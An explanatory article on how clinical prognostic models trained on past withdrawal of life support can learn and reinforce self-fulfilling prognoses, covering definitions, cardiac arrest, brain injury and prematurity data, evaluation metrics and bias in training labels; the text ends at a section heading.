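# Self-fulfilling prognoses in clinical prediction models trained on past withdrawal of care

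## Withdrawal of life support and the models that predict recovery

A prognostic model is a score, formula or machine-learning system that estimates a patient's probability of a future outcome. Researchers have built many for intensive care, to estimate whether someone with a severe brain injury, or an infant born months too early, will recover. They build these models from the records of earlier patients, a large share of whom died after doctors and families decided to stop life support. Nobody knows how those patients would have fared with further treatment. If a model counts their deaths as failures to recover, it partly learns to predict those decisions, and its forecasts may then influence later ones.

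*Brain Dead or Alive* (Bazer, Orwitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a man of 32 whose heart stopped while he was jogging. Doctors resuscitated him, but he stayed in a coma. A brain scan on the sixth day looked unremarkable, and an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) showed an abnormal but nonspecific pattern. His team, which included neurologists, expected a poor neurological recovery, so they postponed a heart procedure. Because of this prognosis, his family chose on day 15 to have his breathing tube removed and to donate his organs. He survived and could soon communicate. Doctors at a second hospital treated him for seizures and infections, which Bazer and colleagues think had kept him unconscious. Three months after the arrest he could walk with a walker, and he later gave his own consent to publish the case.

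If he had died on day 15, as his doctors and family expected, his file would have recorded a coma, an abnormal EEG and a death. A model trained on it would use the coma and the EEG as predictors that a patient will not recover, even though removing the tube had caused the death. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with an invented patient, Hans, who is 62 and comatose after a cardiac arrest. Hans dies after life support is withdrawn whether his poor prognosis was right or wrong, so his death cannot show which it was. Such a prognosis is self-fulfilling because it helps cause the outcome it predicts. The error in the real case was discovered only because the man kept breathing. Because this is a single case, and a fuller work-up might have caught the seizures and infections, it cannot show how common such errors are.

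### Who decides, on what grounds and when

*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 studies of adults with severe brain injury. It defines withdrawal of life support as stopping an ongoing treatment without substituting an equivalent, while fully expecting the patient to die. The treatment is usually a ventilator, a drug that maintains blood pressure, or artificial feeding and fluids. Clinical papers often call this WLST, short for withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy.

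Withdrawal of life support is one kind of limit on care. Others include decisions not to start a treatment and orders not to resuscitate. *Treatment-limiting decisions in patients with severe traumatic brain injury in the Netherlands* (van Erp, van Essen and colleagues, 2024) covers 270 patients with severe head injury at two Dutch trauma centres. Doctors set at least one limit for 117 of them. They withdrew ventilator support from 75 patients, withheld brain surgery from 35 and wrote an order not to resuscitate for 23, with some patients in more than one group.

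A patient who can speak may refuse any treatment. After a severe brain injury, a relative or legal representative must decide for the patient. Trauma patients rarely have an advance directive, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral*, so the surrogate relies on what they know of the patient's earlier wishes.

How much the surrogate's view counts depends on the country. In the United States, surrogates make the decision, but most follow the doctors' forecast, according to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025). They continue life support when doctors see a good chance of recovery and choose withdrawal when doctors see none. In the Dutch hospitals, the responsible physician made the final decision. Relatives took part in 75.2% of cases, and in one case the team stopped treatment without their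 consent. A hospital can also refuse a family's request to stop treatment. *Withdrawal of Clinically Assisted Nutrition and Hydration for a Patient* describes a 61-year-old woman in Qatar whose family asked doctors to end her tube feeding, citing her wish not to live in a vegetative state. The hospital declined because she had left no advance directive, and the family sought to transfer her to the United Kingdom so that doctors there could end the feeding.

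Doctors usually withdraw life support because treatment is futile (the patient is dying despite it, or almost certainly will), because they or the relatives expect a level of disability they consider unacceptable, or because of the patient's own wishes. In the Dutch study, the main reason in 78 of the 117 cases was that the patient could not survive. In another 36 it was a very poor expected quality of life, which physicians raised in 19 cases and relatives in 17. The patient's known or reconstructed preference was the main reason in one case. Van Erp and colleagues took only one main reason from each chart, so patients' wishes may well have influenced more of the decisions.

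Still, nearly all of these reasons are forecasts. Even a patient's wish usually depends on one. If a woman once said she would rather die than live in a vegetative state, she has asked for withdrawal only if she is likely to end up in one. In its 2025 guidelines on care after cardiac arrest, the Resuscitation Council UK asks doctors to keep the discussion of withdrawal separate from the assessment of neurological prognosis, and to also consider age, other illnesses, general organ function and the patient's preferences.

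Many withdrawal decisions come early. The Dutch doctors made 50.4% of theirs within three days of the injury. *Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults* (Chapalain, Huet and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar share for head-injured patients in 235 intensive care units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where 52.3% of withdrawal decisions came in the first three days of intensive care.

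### Four clinical settings

Cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's oxygen supply, and many resuscitated patients remain in a coma. Most of those who wake do so within about three days of resuscitation, or of rewarming if they were cooled, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*. For the rest, doctors look for signs of severe brain damage in reflexes, the EEG, blood markers and brain scans, and guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before drawing a conclusion.

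Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, excluding those who died after life support was withdrawn solely because of their advance directive. Of these patients, 714 left hospital alive. Of the 1,677 who died, 867, just over half, did so after life support was withdrawn for a poor neurological prognosis, at a median of 76 hours after the arrest. Another 564 died of organ failure or a second arrest, and 246 met the criteria for brain death. Elmer and colleagues treat the outcomes of the first two groups, 1,431 patients in all, as uncertain, because doctors may also have withheld some treatments from the patients with failing organs.

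Traumatic brain injury is damage from an outside force, such as a fall or a road crash. Doctors usually call it severe when the patient scores 3 to 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully awake). Between 25 and 45% of patients with severe injury die in the short term, yet up to 37% have a good functional recovery 20 years on, and a 2024 guideline calls functional outcome "extremely difficult" to predict. Chapalain and colleagues studied 45,684 patients with mild to severe injuries. The share of hospital deaths that followed a decision to withdraw life support rose from 30.7% in 2009–2010 to 57.8% in 2023–2024. The Dutch study found a higher share, 116 of 122 hospital deaths, but it counted every limit on care and covered only severe injuries.

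In an intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH), a vessel bursts and blood collects inside the brain tissue. Doctors often rate its severity with the ICH score, which gives 0 to 6 points based on age, level of consciousness, and the size, location and spread of the bleed. In *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found documented withdrawal of life support in 1,556 of 2,129 hospital deaths (73.1%) in a registry of Florida hospitals. Of all 3,393 withdrawal decisions, 38% came within 48 hours of arrival.

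Extreme prematurity means birth before 28 weeks of pregnancy. *End of life care in the setting of extreme prematurity* (Wilkinson and Bertaud, 2023) reports that more than 80% of infants born at 26 or 27 weeks survive, while 70 to 80% of those born at 22 weeks die. In what Wilkinson and Bertaud call the "grey zone", near the lower end of this range, the parents' decision before the birth determines whether the infant receives intensive care or only comfort care. In a large American study, two thirds of deaths among extremely premature infants followed a decision to withhold or withdraw life support. Wilkinson and Bertaud describe such decisions as much less common in East Asia, but that cannot be true of the whole region. In Guangdong, China, 768 of 1,156 deaths among infants of extremely low birth weight followed withdrawal, according to *Short term outcomes of extremely low birth weight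 infants*.

Local practice varies widely. *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit* cites a review of 56 studies of intensive care in general, in which withdrawal preceded 42.3% of deaths on average, ranging from 0 to 84.1%. Deaths in one hospital's records may therefore be far more likely to follow a decision to withdraw life support than deaths in another's.

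### From past records to a prediction

To build a prognostic model, researchers take a set of past patients and collect two kinds of information about each. The predictors are what doctors knew at the time of the forecast, such as age and test results. The label is the outcome in the patient's record, which the model has to predict. A fitting procedure then chooses a weight for each predictor so that the model's estimates match the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a standard method, the estimated probability is

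$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where the $x$ values are the predictors and the $b$ values are the weights. Machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, can capture more complicated patterns, but they need labels just the same.

The out-of-hospital cardiac arrest (OHCA) score is one of three scores that Amacher, Blatter and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest*. A doctor enters the first heart rhythm, the minutes before resuscitation began, the minutes it lasted, and the blood levels of creatinine and lactate. A total of 2.0 corresponds to a 25% risk of a poor outcome, 17.4 to 50% and 32.5 to 75%.

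A model can fit the quirks of its training records and then fail on new patients, so researchers set some records aside for testing. Massad and colleagues split theirs at random, with 70% for training, 15% for adjusting the models and 15% for the final test. They trained the models to predict the decision to withdraw life support, whereas most prognostic models predict death or disability.

A doctor at the bedside wants to know whether a patient would recover if life support continued. No record contains that outcome for a patient who died after withdrawal. Schoeffer and colleagues studied 2,676 patients after cardiac arrest and defined recovery as regaining the ability to follow spoken commands and leaving hospital alive. They had a known label for 1,026 patients (38.3%) and treated the label as unknowable for the other 1,650, who had died after withdrawal.

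### What counts as a good outcome

Studies of survivors grade recovery on a scale and then usually divide the scale into two categories. Three scales are common. According to *Multimodal Prediction of 3- and 12-Month Outcomes in ICU Patients*, the Cerebral Performance Category emphasizes consciousness, the modified Rankin Scale emphasizes walking, and the extended Glasgow Outcome Scale covers a broader range of functions, including work and social life.

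| Scale | Typical use | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral Performance Category (CPC) | Cardiac arrest | 1: no or minor deficits; 2: moderate disability, independent in daily life; 3: severe disability, dependent on others; 4: coma or vegetative state; 5: death or brain death |
| Modified Rankin Scale (mRS) | Stroke, including brain haemorrhage | 0: no symptoms; 1: no significant disability; 2: slight disability; 3: needs some help but walks alone; 4: needs help with most activities; 5: needs constant care; 6: death |
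| Glasgow Outcome Scale (GOS) | Traumatic brain injury | 1: death; 2: vegetative state; 3: severe disability; 4: moderate disability; 5: good recovery. The extended version (GOS-E) has eight grades |

High numbers are bad on the CPC and the mRS and good on the GOS, but the cutoff for a good outcome matters more than the direction of the scale. The cutoff is CPC 1 or 2 for the OHCA and CAHP cardiac-arrest scores, but only CPC 1 for GO-FAR. Elmer and colleagues accept CPC 1 to 3 at discharge, reasoning that most patients improve in the following months. A patient who leaves hospital conscious but dependent on others therefore has a good outcome in their study and a poor one under the OHCA score.

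Studies also use different cutoffs on the mRS. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the plan for a study within a clinical trial, defines a poor outcome as mRS 4 to 6 and repeats the analysis with 5 to 6. *Prognostic effects of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) start time* counts only patients at 0 or 1 as free of disability. Two models that predict a "good outcome" may therefore define it differently.

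### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also called the C-statistic). It equals the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. For example, a model might give risks of 90% and 40% to two patients who died, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three who survived. Of the six possible pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, the model ranks five correctly, failing only on the pair with 40% and 50%, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Amacher and colleagues call 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 good and anything above 0.9 excellent.

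The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving all five risks in the example leaves it at 0.83, but a patient whose predicted risk was 90% now has one of 45%, which could lead to a very different conversation with the family. This change does affect calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a poor outcome, about 80 of them should have one. If only 60 do, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes is 60/80, or 0.75, and the model is too pessimistic.

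A ratio of 1 does not guarantee accurate predictions, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that assigns a 90% risk to 50 patients and a 10% risk to 50 others predicts 50 poor outcomes in total. Its ratio will be 1 even if every patient's true risk is 50%.

Both measures compare predictions only with labels. If a model predicts a 95% risk of death and the patient dies after life support is withdrawn, the prediction counts as correct, whether or not she would have recovered with continued treatment.

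## What makes a prognosis self-fulfilling

A prognosis is self-fulfilling when it changes the patient's treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. In intensive care, the predicted outcome is usually death or severe disability, and the change in treatment is usually withdrawal of life support.

The size of the effect depends on how far the forecast shifts the decision and on how the patient would have fared with more treatment. Suppose a patient's chance of dying under continued treatment is $d$, and withdrawal always leads to death. If a forecast raises the chance of withdrawal from $w_0$ to $w_1$, it raises the chance of death by

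$$(w_1 - w_0)(1 - d)$$

For a patient with an 80% chance of dying under treatment, a forecast that raises the chance of withdrawal from 10% to 90% adds 16 percentage points to the risk of death. The forecast adds nothing if the decision stays the same, or if the patient was certain to die even with treatment.

Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. People must find the prediction credible, they must act on it, their actions must be able to affect the outcome, and the predicted outcome must occur because of what they do. Credibility need not come from evidence, since a family may trust the doctor's authority and staff may accept whatever a monitor displays.

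The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first and leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a bank that fails because depositors believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Later writers changed the definition in different ways. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He also requires that some of the people involved misread the outcome as proof that they were right. The medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson, writing about intensive care in 2009, counted any prediction that independently raises the probability of the predicted outcome. Mertens and colleagues require that the outcome occur because of the prediction, but not that it was avoidable.

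### Four patients

These differences matter when we apply the definitions to particular patients. Suppose doctors predict a poor outcome for four people in a coma, and all four die after life support is withdrawn. Mertens invented the first two, Avery and Blake.

Avery would have died even with treatment. Merton's definition excludes this case because the forecast was true from the start, and Biggs's excludes it because a more hopeful forecast would have changed only the date and manner of death. Mertens includes it because withdrawal was still the actual cause of death, and she calls such a prophecy "operative". She compares Avery to a boxer who is killed by a blow shortly before his heart would have failed. Under Wilkinson's definition, whether the forecast was self-fulfilling depends on what anyone could have known. If Avery had a 95% chance of dying with treatment, the forecast raised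 it to nearly 100%, and nobody can know that this increase made no difference.

Blake would have recovered without severe disability. Most people have this case in mind, and Mertens calls it "transformative" because the prediction changed the outcome. Biggs's definition might exclude it if everyone understands that withdrawal caused the death and nobody takes the death as proof of the forecast, because then nobody has misread anything. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, still count the prognosis as self-fulfilling, although they point out that doctors who withdraw life support usually know what will follow.

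Clara would have survived with severe disability, so whether her prognosis was self-fulfilling depends on what her doctors predicted. If they predicted death, they were wrong, and the prediction came true only because care was withdrawn. A prediction of "poor outcome", a category that commonly includes both death and severe disability, would have been right with or without withdrawal, which changed her outcome from severe disability to death. A study that uses this category will record no error, although she lost her life. Whether death was worse for her than survival depends on what she would have thought of living with severe disability, which the outcome scale does not measure.

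Daniel had an advance directive that refused prolonged ventilation whatever his chances, and his doctors followed it. They had also written a pessimistic forecast in his chart, but it played no part in the decision, so his prognosis was not self-fulfilling under any of the definitions. His death is as uninformative as Blake's about whether he would have recovered. If the directive had applied only when recovery was unlikely, the decision would have depended on a forecast.

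A definition that includes Avery is more useful to anyone who works with patient records, because Avery's file and Blake's file look the same. A researcher who counts only the avoidable deaths as self-fulfilling has no way to identify them.

### Wrong, self-defeating and reasonable forecasts

A forecast can be wrong without being self-fulfilling. If doctors predict a poor outcome but continue treatment, and the patient recovers, the recovery shows that the forecast was wrong. The jogger whose family had his breathing tube removed is a borderline case. His doctors' forecast led to the withdrawal and raised his risk of death, which is enough to make it self-fulfilling by Wilkinson's definition, but not by Mertens's, because he kept breathing.

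Some predictions prevent the event they predict. A woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which gives her a high risk of breast cancer, may have both breasts removed and never develop the disease. Mertens calls this a self-defeating prediction and notes that most medical tests are meant to produce such predictions. Merton called it a "suicidal prophecy". A self-defeating prediction can look wrong afterwards even though it was accurate when the doctor made it, while a self-fulfilling one can look accurate even if it was worthless.

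King and Mertens illustrate the contrast with police captains who receive computer forecasts of where crime will occur. A software fault has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, the officers record more crime there, and she concludes that the system works. Another rotates the officers who go there without changing their number. Because this cannot make the forecasts come true, she finds that they fail and looks for the reason.

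Finally, a self-fulfilling prognosis can be part of a good decision. If the forecast is sound and the patient would not have wanted the life that treatment offered, withdrawal may be the right choice, even though it causes the death. Wilkinson's argument is largely about separating how an outcome came about, which is what "self-fulfilling" describes, from whether anyone acted wrongly.

### Wilkinson's argument

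Wilkinson begins by observing that doctors and families deciding whether to continue life support need to know how often similar patients survive with full treatment. But when many patients die after their care is limited, the recorded death rate includes both deaths that full treatment could not have prevented and deaths that it might have prevented. The rate alone therefore cannot show whether high mortality led doctors to expect death or resulted from that expectation.

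He then describes a flaw in each way of finding the missing rate. Researchers can hide a new test's results from the treating doctors, but the doctors will still withdraw life support on other grounds, which may be correlated with those results. Treating every patient fully would reveal the rate, but it would prolong the dying of some and override the wishes of others. Randomly assigning patients to withdrawal would be unethical. Records from before doctors began to limit care describe outdated treatment. Patients who received full treatment despite a poor prognosis are the most useful group, though they may be younger or fitter than the rest, and their doctors may have limited their care in other ways, for instance by agreeing not to resuscitate them.

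The most obvious moral objection is that self-fulfilling forecasts cause extra deaths. Wilkinson accepts that they do. He imagines a group of patients with multiple organ failure who each have a 1% chance of surviving if they undergo long and unpleasant treatment. If only 10% of families ask to continue, survival in the group falls to 0.1%. Withdrawing life support must lower survival unless death is certain, so self-fulfilment is inevitable when doctors withdraw it from patients who might have lived. He does not think that this alone makes withdrawal wrong.

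Doctors may also feel responsible for such deaths. In response, Wilkinson distinguishes what a person ought to do given the evidence from what they ought to do given all the facts. A doctor who acts on strong evidence that a patient will die can make the right decision in the first sense, even if the patient would have lived.

The objection he takes most seriously concerns honesty. Parents expecting a birth at 22 or 23 weeks may hear that no infant born so early has survived at the hospital. If the staff never gave those infants intensive care, this is true but misleading. The parents need to know the chance of survival with full treatment, and doctors who do not know it should say so.

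Some doctors and families think that any real chance of recovery rules out withdrawal. Wilkinson answers with a calculation. Give death after withdrawal a value of 0 and survival without impairment a value of 1. Suppose that treatment carries a 10% chance of survival with severe impairment, valued at −0.5, and a 10% chance of death after a long hospital stay, valued at −0.3. If $p$ is the chance of survival without impairment, and an early death also counts as 0, the expected value of treatment is

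$$p - (0.10 \times 0.5) - (0.10 \times 0.3) = p - 0.08$$

Withdrawal is therefore the better choice when $p$ is below 8%. The values are only illustrative, and a family could reasonably choose others.

The calculation also shows how much the moral argument depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. If past withdrawals make $p$ look like 4% when it is 12%, the family will choose withdrawal although their values favour treatment. The inevitability argument shows that some self-fulfilment will occur under any policy that allows withdrawal before death is certain, but the amount can vary enormously. In Wilkinson's example, where the true chance of survival is 1%, withdrawing treatment from 90% of patients leads to about 9 avoidable deaths per 1,000 patients. If the true chance were 20%, the same practice would lead to 180.

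Wilkinson therefore recommends that researchers keep the results of new tests out of treatment decisions where possible, and study other prognostic factors alongside the tests. They should also follow patients whose treatment continues despite a poor prognosis and report on them separately. Wilkinson also recommends that doctors tell families whether a survival rate comes from patients who received full treatment.

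### Mistakes that nobody can see

Mertens and her colleagues are concerned with what researchers can learn from a withdrawal of care, more than with whether it was right. If doctors make a hopeful forecast and continue treatment, a bad outcome shows that they were wrong. But if they make a pessimistic forecast and withdraw life support, as with Hans, the outcome looks the same whether or not the forecast was correct. Mertens and her colleagues conclude that researchers can never use the outcome of a self-fulfilling forecast to judge the test it was based on.

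Withdrawing life support can make a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 patients would recover with continued treatment, and a test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 4 of them, an error rate of 20%. If doctors withdraw life support from 3 of those 4 and the 3 die, only 17 patients recover, one of whom had a bad test result. The error rate then appears to be 1 in 17, or about 6%.

Keeping a new test's results secret from doctors does not fully prevent self-fulfilling prognoses, because doctors may still act on an older test that is wrong. After a cardiac arrest, doctors often stimulate a nerve in the arm and check whether the signal reaches the brain. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that the absence of this signal wrongly predicts a poor outcome in 7.7% of cases. If doctors withdraw life support because of such a wrong prediction, the patient dies, and researchers judge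 the new test against that death. They would then mark the new test wrong for correctly predicting recovery and right for repeating the older test's mistake.

Studies also rarely report keeping their results from the treating doctors. In a review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only 9 of 73 did. Doctors may have good reason to look, since an EEG recorded for research can also reveal treatable seizures. But a doctor who already suspects that patients with a certain EEG pattern will not recover may withdraw life support when it appears, and the death then seems to confirm the suspicion.

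The distortion can continue after a test enters practice. Hospitals record each test result and the patient's outcome, and developers use these records to train the next version. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, warn that AI could make the problem worse by learning from the results of its own predictions. They suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and comparing them with the outcomes of patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. They acknowledge that this would reduce the amount of usable data. It also requires a record of why each patient's treatment stopped.

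Mertens and colleagues give researchers three guidelines:

- When they compare a new test with an old one, they should use an estimate of the old test's errors that takes withdrawal into account.
- They should keep treating staff unaware of research results where possible, and remove a patient from the dataset if the staff ask for those results to guide treatment.
- They should ideally not train new models on outcomes that current tests have influenced. If they do, they should flag the problem and discuss how to reduce it.

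These rules are sensible but hard to follow. Self-fulfilment makes it difficult to get an unbiased estimate of the old test's errors. Removing patients whose doctors asked for the results could also skew the sample, since doctors are probably most likely to ask about the hardest cases. Mertens and colleagues suggest working with researchers in countries where withdrawal is rare, but caution that poorer intensive care or pressure on resources there may affect outcomes too.

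The conclusion about unreliable feedback applies to patients who died after withdrawal of life support. Patients who stay on life support despite a bad test result can still reveal the test's errors, and researchers know from such cases that even the best tests sometimes fail. Examining the brain after death may also help in some cases. How often the test is wrong among everyone else remains unknown.

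### Weighing the two errors

A wrong decision about life support can mean that a patient dies who would have had a life they valued, or that a patient survives in a state they would have refused. Doctors see only the second kind of mistake. They meet patients who survive with terrible injuries and remember their families' distress, but they never see the recoveries that some patients who died would have made. Mertens and colleagues argue that this may make doctors more pessimistic, on top of the ordinary human tendency to avoid a great harm even if that means giving up a comparable benefit.

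There is still a serious case for accepting some self-fulfilment. Treatment can itself cause harm. Donaldson (2021), in *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment*, notes that most patients describe intensive care as significantly unpleasant, so those who die despite it have a worse death than they might have had. Waiting can also remove options. Soon after a severe brain injury, a patient may depend on a ventilator, and stopping it will usually lead to death. A few weeks later, the patient may be breathing unaided but still unconscious, and the family may have to wait for an infection that doctors can leave untreated. Ethicists call the early period the "window of opportunity", and fear of missing it is a reason to decide while the prognosis is still uncertain.

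In *Burying our mistakes*, Graham (2020) replies that hospitals can remove this pressure by changing later care. When the prognosis is uncertain and the patient's wishes are unknown, he would have doctors treat aggressively at first, then withdraw life support, including artificial food and fluids, if it becomes clear that the patient will not recover to a level they would accept. As long as families can refuse tube feeding, they can still let the patient die later, so they do not have to accept an early death to avoid a fate they consider worse.

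Waiting also improves the forecast, though slowly. Graham cites 1994 figures for adults in a vegetative state after a head injury. The chance of recovery was 33% for those in that state for less than three months, 13% at three to six months, and 6% at six to twelve months. He thinks 72 hours is too short a wait in most cases, but he sets no fixed limit because injuries and patients' values differ too much.

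He accepts that some patients will suffer more under this policy. In his example, aggressive treatment raises the chance of a good recovery from 10% to 25%, and he thinks the family should refuse it if they believe the patient would not consider those 15 points worth the suffering. In an analysis of head injury he cites, which includes nursing care and lost productivity, the estimated lifetime cost for a 20-year-old was about $1.26 million with aggressive care and $1.36 million with routine care. Aggressive care remained cheaper up to the age of 80.

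Many clinicians also find it harder to stop a treatment than to withhold it. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* argues that the two are ethically equivalent when all else is equal, and suggests that the preference for withholding may be a cognitive bias. If so, the bias encourages early decisions on weak evidence. Graham's proposal requires only that both are permissible once treatment no longer benefits the patient, not that they are equivalent.

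The weakest point in his proposal is that it works only where doctors can and will stop tube feeding later, which the Qatari hospital refused to do. Where law, custom or the family's reluctance prevents withdrawal, early treatment can leave a patient trapped, and the argument for an early decision is much stronger.

Uncertainty about what patients want complicates decisions both to withdraw treatment and to continue it. Prince and colleagues cite research in which surrogates misjudged the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases, and a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care over time. A family may therefore choose withdrawal for someone who would have accepted the disability, or continue treatment for someone who would have hated it. A mistaken decision to continue is easier to correct, as long as the family can still stop treatment.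 This favours waiting when the early forecast is weak and nobody knows the patient's wishes, but it gives no reason to override a patient who clearly refused such treatment in advance.

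## What a model learns from patients whose care was withdrawn

Hospital records contain only the outcome under the care each patient received, so researchers estimating recovery under continued treatment have to make some assumption about what would have happened to the patients who died after withdrawal.

Suppose 100 comatose patients have the same worrying test result. Doctors withdraw life support from 80 of them, who all die. The other 20 stay on life support, and 5 recover. A researcher who counts every death as a poor outcome calculates a recovery rate of 5% (5 of 100). Another researcher, who excludes the 80 patients whose life support was withdrawn, calculates 25% (5 of 20). A family might well choose differently after hearing 25% than after hearing 5%.

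The two researchers have made different assumptions about the 80. If $r$ is the share of them who would have recovered with continued treatment, the recovery rate for the whole group is

$$\frac{5 + 80r}{100}$$

Counting the deaths as poor outcomes sets $r$ to 0, which assumes that doctors never withdrew life support from anyone who would have recovered. Dropping the patients whose care was withdrawn sets $r$ to 25%, the rate among those who continued, which assumes that the doctors' choices were unrelated to the patients' chances. Both assumptions are hard to believe, because doctors try to identify the patients with the worst chances and sometimes get it wrong. If 8 of the 80 would have recovered, $r$ is 10% and the true rate is 13%. But the records don't show whether the number is 0, 8 or 20. Without any assumption about the 80, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

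Healy, Edlow and Bodien (2025), in *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, made the same comparison in a computer simulation, where they could know every patient's true outcome. They generated 10,000 datasets of 500 patients with head injuries and gave each patient an outcome at six months. The true chance of a good outcome, meaning at least partial independence at home, was 27.5%. They then simulated withdrawing life support from about a quarter of the patients, using six different rules to choose them, and estimated the chance of a good outcome from the remaining patients.

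| How the simulation chose patients for withdrawal | Estimate with withdrawn patients left out | Estimate with withdrawn patients counted as poor outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.5% | 20.7% |
| Only from patients who would have had a poor outcome | 36.9% | 27.5% |
| By age | 30.0% | 22.4% |
| By six recorded characteristics, including age | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| By one unrecorded characteristic | 30.0% | 22.4% |
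| By all seven characteristics | 34.1% | 25.4% |

Each method gives the right answer only when its own assumption is true. Under the other four rules, the true value lies between the two estimates. Healy and colleagues think the last rule is closest to real practice. The errors in their simulation are fairly small because most of the simulated patients stayed on treatment. Errors could be much larger after cardiac arrest, where patients whose care was withdrawn can be the majority.

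### How a decision becomes a predictor

A prognostic model makes this kind of estimate for many combinations of test results and other characteristics at once. If its developers count every death as a poor outcome, and withdrawal always leads to death, then for patients with characteristics $x$ the model estimates

$$P(\text{continued treatment} \mid x) \times P(\text{recovery} \mid x, \text{continued treatment})$$

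The first factor, the share of patients kept on life support, describes what doctors did. In the example it is 20%, and multiplying it by the 25% recovery rate among those patients gives 5%. If the doctors had withdrawn life support from all 100 patients, the model would have learned that nobody with this test result recovers, even though the patients were the same.

In this way even a worthless test can become a strong predictor. Suppose an EEG pattern has no bearing on recovery, so that 40 of 100 patients with the pattern would recover, and 40 of 100 without it. Doctors believe the pattern is ominous, so they withdraw life support from half of the patients who have it, regardless of their actual chances of recovery, and from none of the rest. The records will show 20 recoveries among patients with the pattern and 40 among those without. A model trained on these records will predict a 20%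 chance of recovery for the next patient with the pattern, and it will look perfectly calibrated when its developers test it on other patients from the same hospital.

Real data show signs of this effect. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,254 comatose patients at two American centres, 29% of whom woke up. They built one model that treated a patient's potential to wake as unknown once doctors had withdrawn life support for a poor neurological prognosis, and a second that counted these patients as having failed to wake. A third model estimated each patient's chance of withdrawal. For patients with a higher chance of withdrawal, the second model's predictions were systematically more pessimistic than the first's, as one would expect if it had partly learned the doctors' decisions. The comparison cannot show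 which model was more accurate, because the patients whose life support was withdrawn may have been sicker in ways that the data did not capture.

A model can learn these decisions only if the data contain enough information to predict them. Massad and colleagues trained models to predict withdrawal itself after brain haemorrhage. Ayham Alkhachroum, a neurologist at the University of Miami, and his colleagues did the same for severe head injury. They wanted to learn what drives the decision besides the severity of the injury, according to *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (2025). They used records of 155,639 patients from an American trauma database covering 2017 to 2021. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 32,385 (20.8%), at a median of 46.4 hours.

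Their model predicted withdrawal with an AUC of 0.875 using information available at admission. Adding information from the rest of the hospital stay raised the AUC only to 0.896. Much of what distinguishes patients whose care was withdrawn from other patients is therefore known at admission, and a model meant to predict recovery can use the same information to predict who will die after a withdrawal.

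The three most important predictors of withdrawal were the patient's age, the best level of consciousness in the emergency department, and how often the hospital withdrew life support. The last describes the hospital rather than the patient, so two people with the same injury can end up with different labels because ambulances took them to different hospitals. Alkhachroum and his colleagues conclude that a hospital's culture strongly influences withdrawal whatever the patient's condition. Some hospitals may also receive worse injuries that the database describes poorly, which would explain part of the difference between hospitals.

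Decisions to withdraw life support could be predictable even if they were all correct, for example if doctors withdrew it only from patients with no chance of recovery. The result shows that the data contain information a model could use to predict withdrawal, but not how many of the patients whose life support was withdrawn would have recovered.

De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, reviewed research on bias in machine learning and identified four ways in which models can reproduce or worsen self-fulfilling prophecies:

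- A model can absorb doctors' mistaken beliefs when its developers do not account for treatment decisions. This is common, because the data leave out many of the things clinicians do.
- Doctors and models can reinforce each other's errors.
- A model can make a wrong prediction of its own, which then comes true because doctors act on it.
- A decision that was right when doctors made it can become the basis of a self-fulfilling prophecy once medicine has improved.

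In the fourth case, counting past withdrawals as poor outcomes can mislead even if every past decision was correct. Suppose a certain injury was always fatal in 2010, and doctors rightly withdrew life support from everyone who had it. A new treatment could now save a third of patients with this injury. A model trained on the old records will still predict death, and if doctors follow it, no patient will live long enough to show that the prediction is out of date.

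### Selective labels

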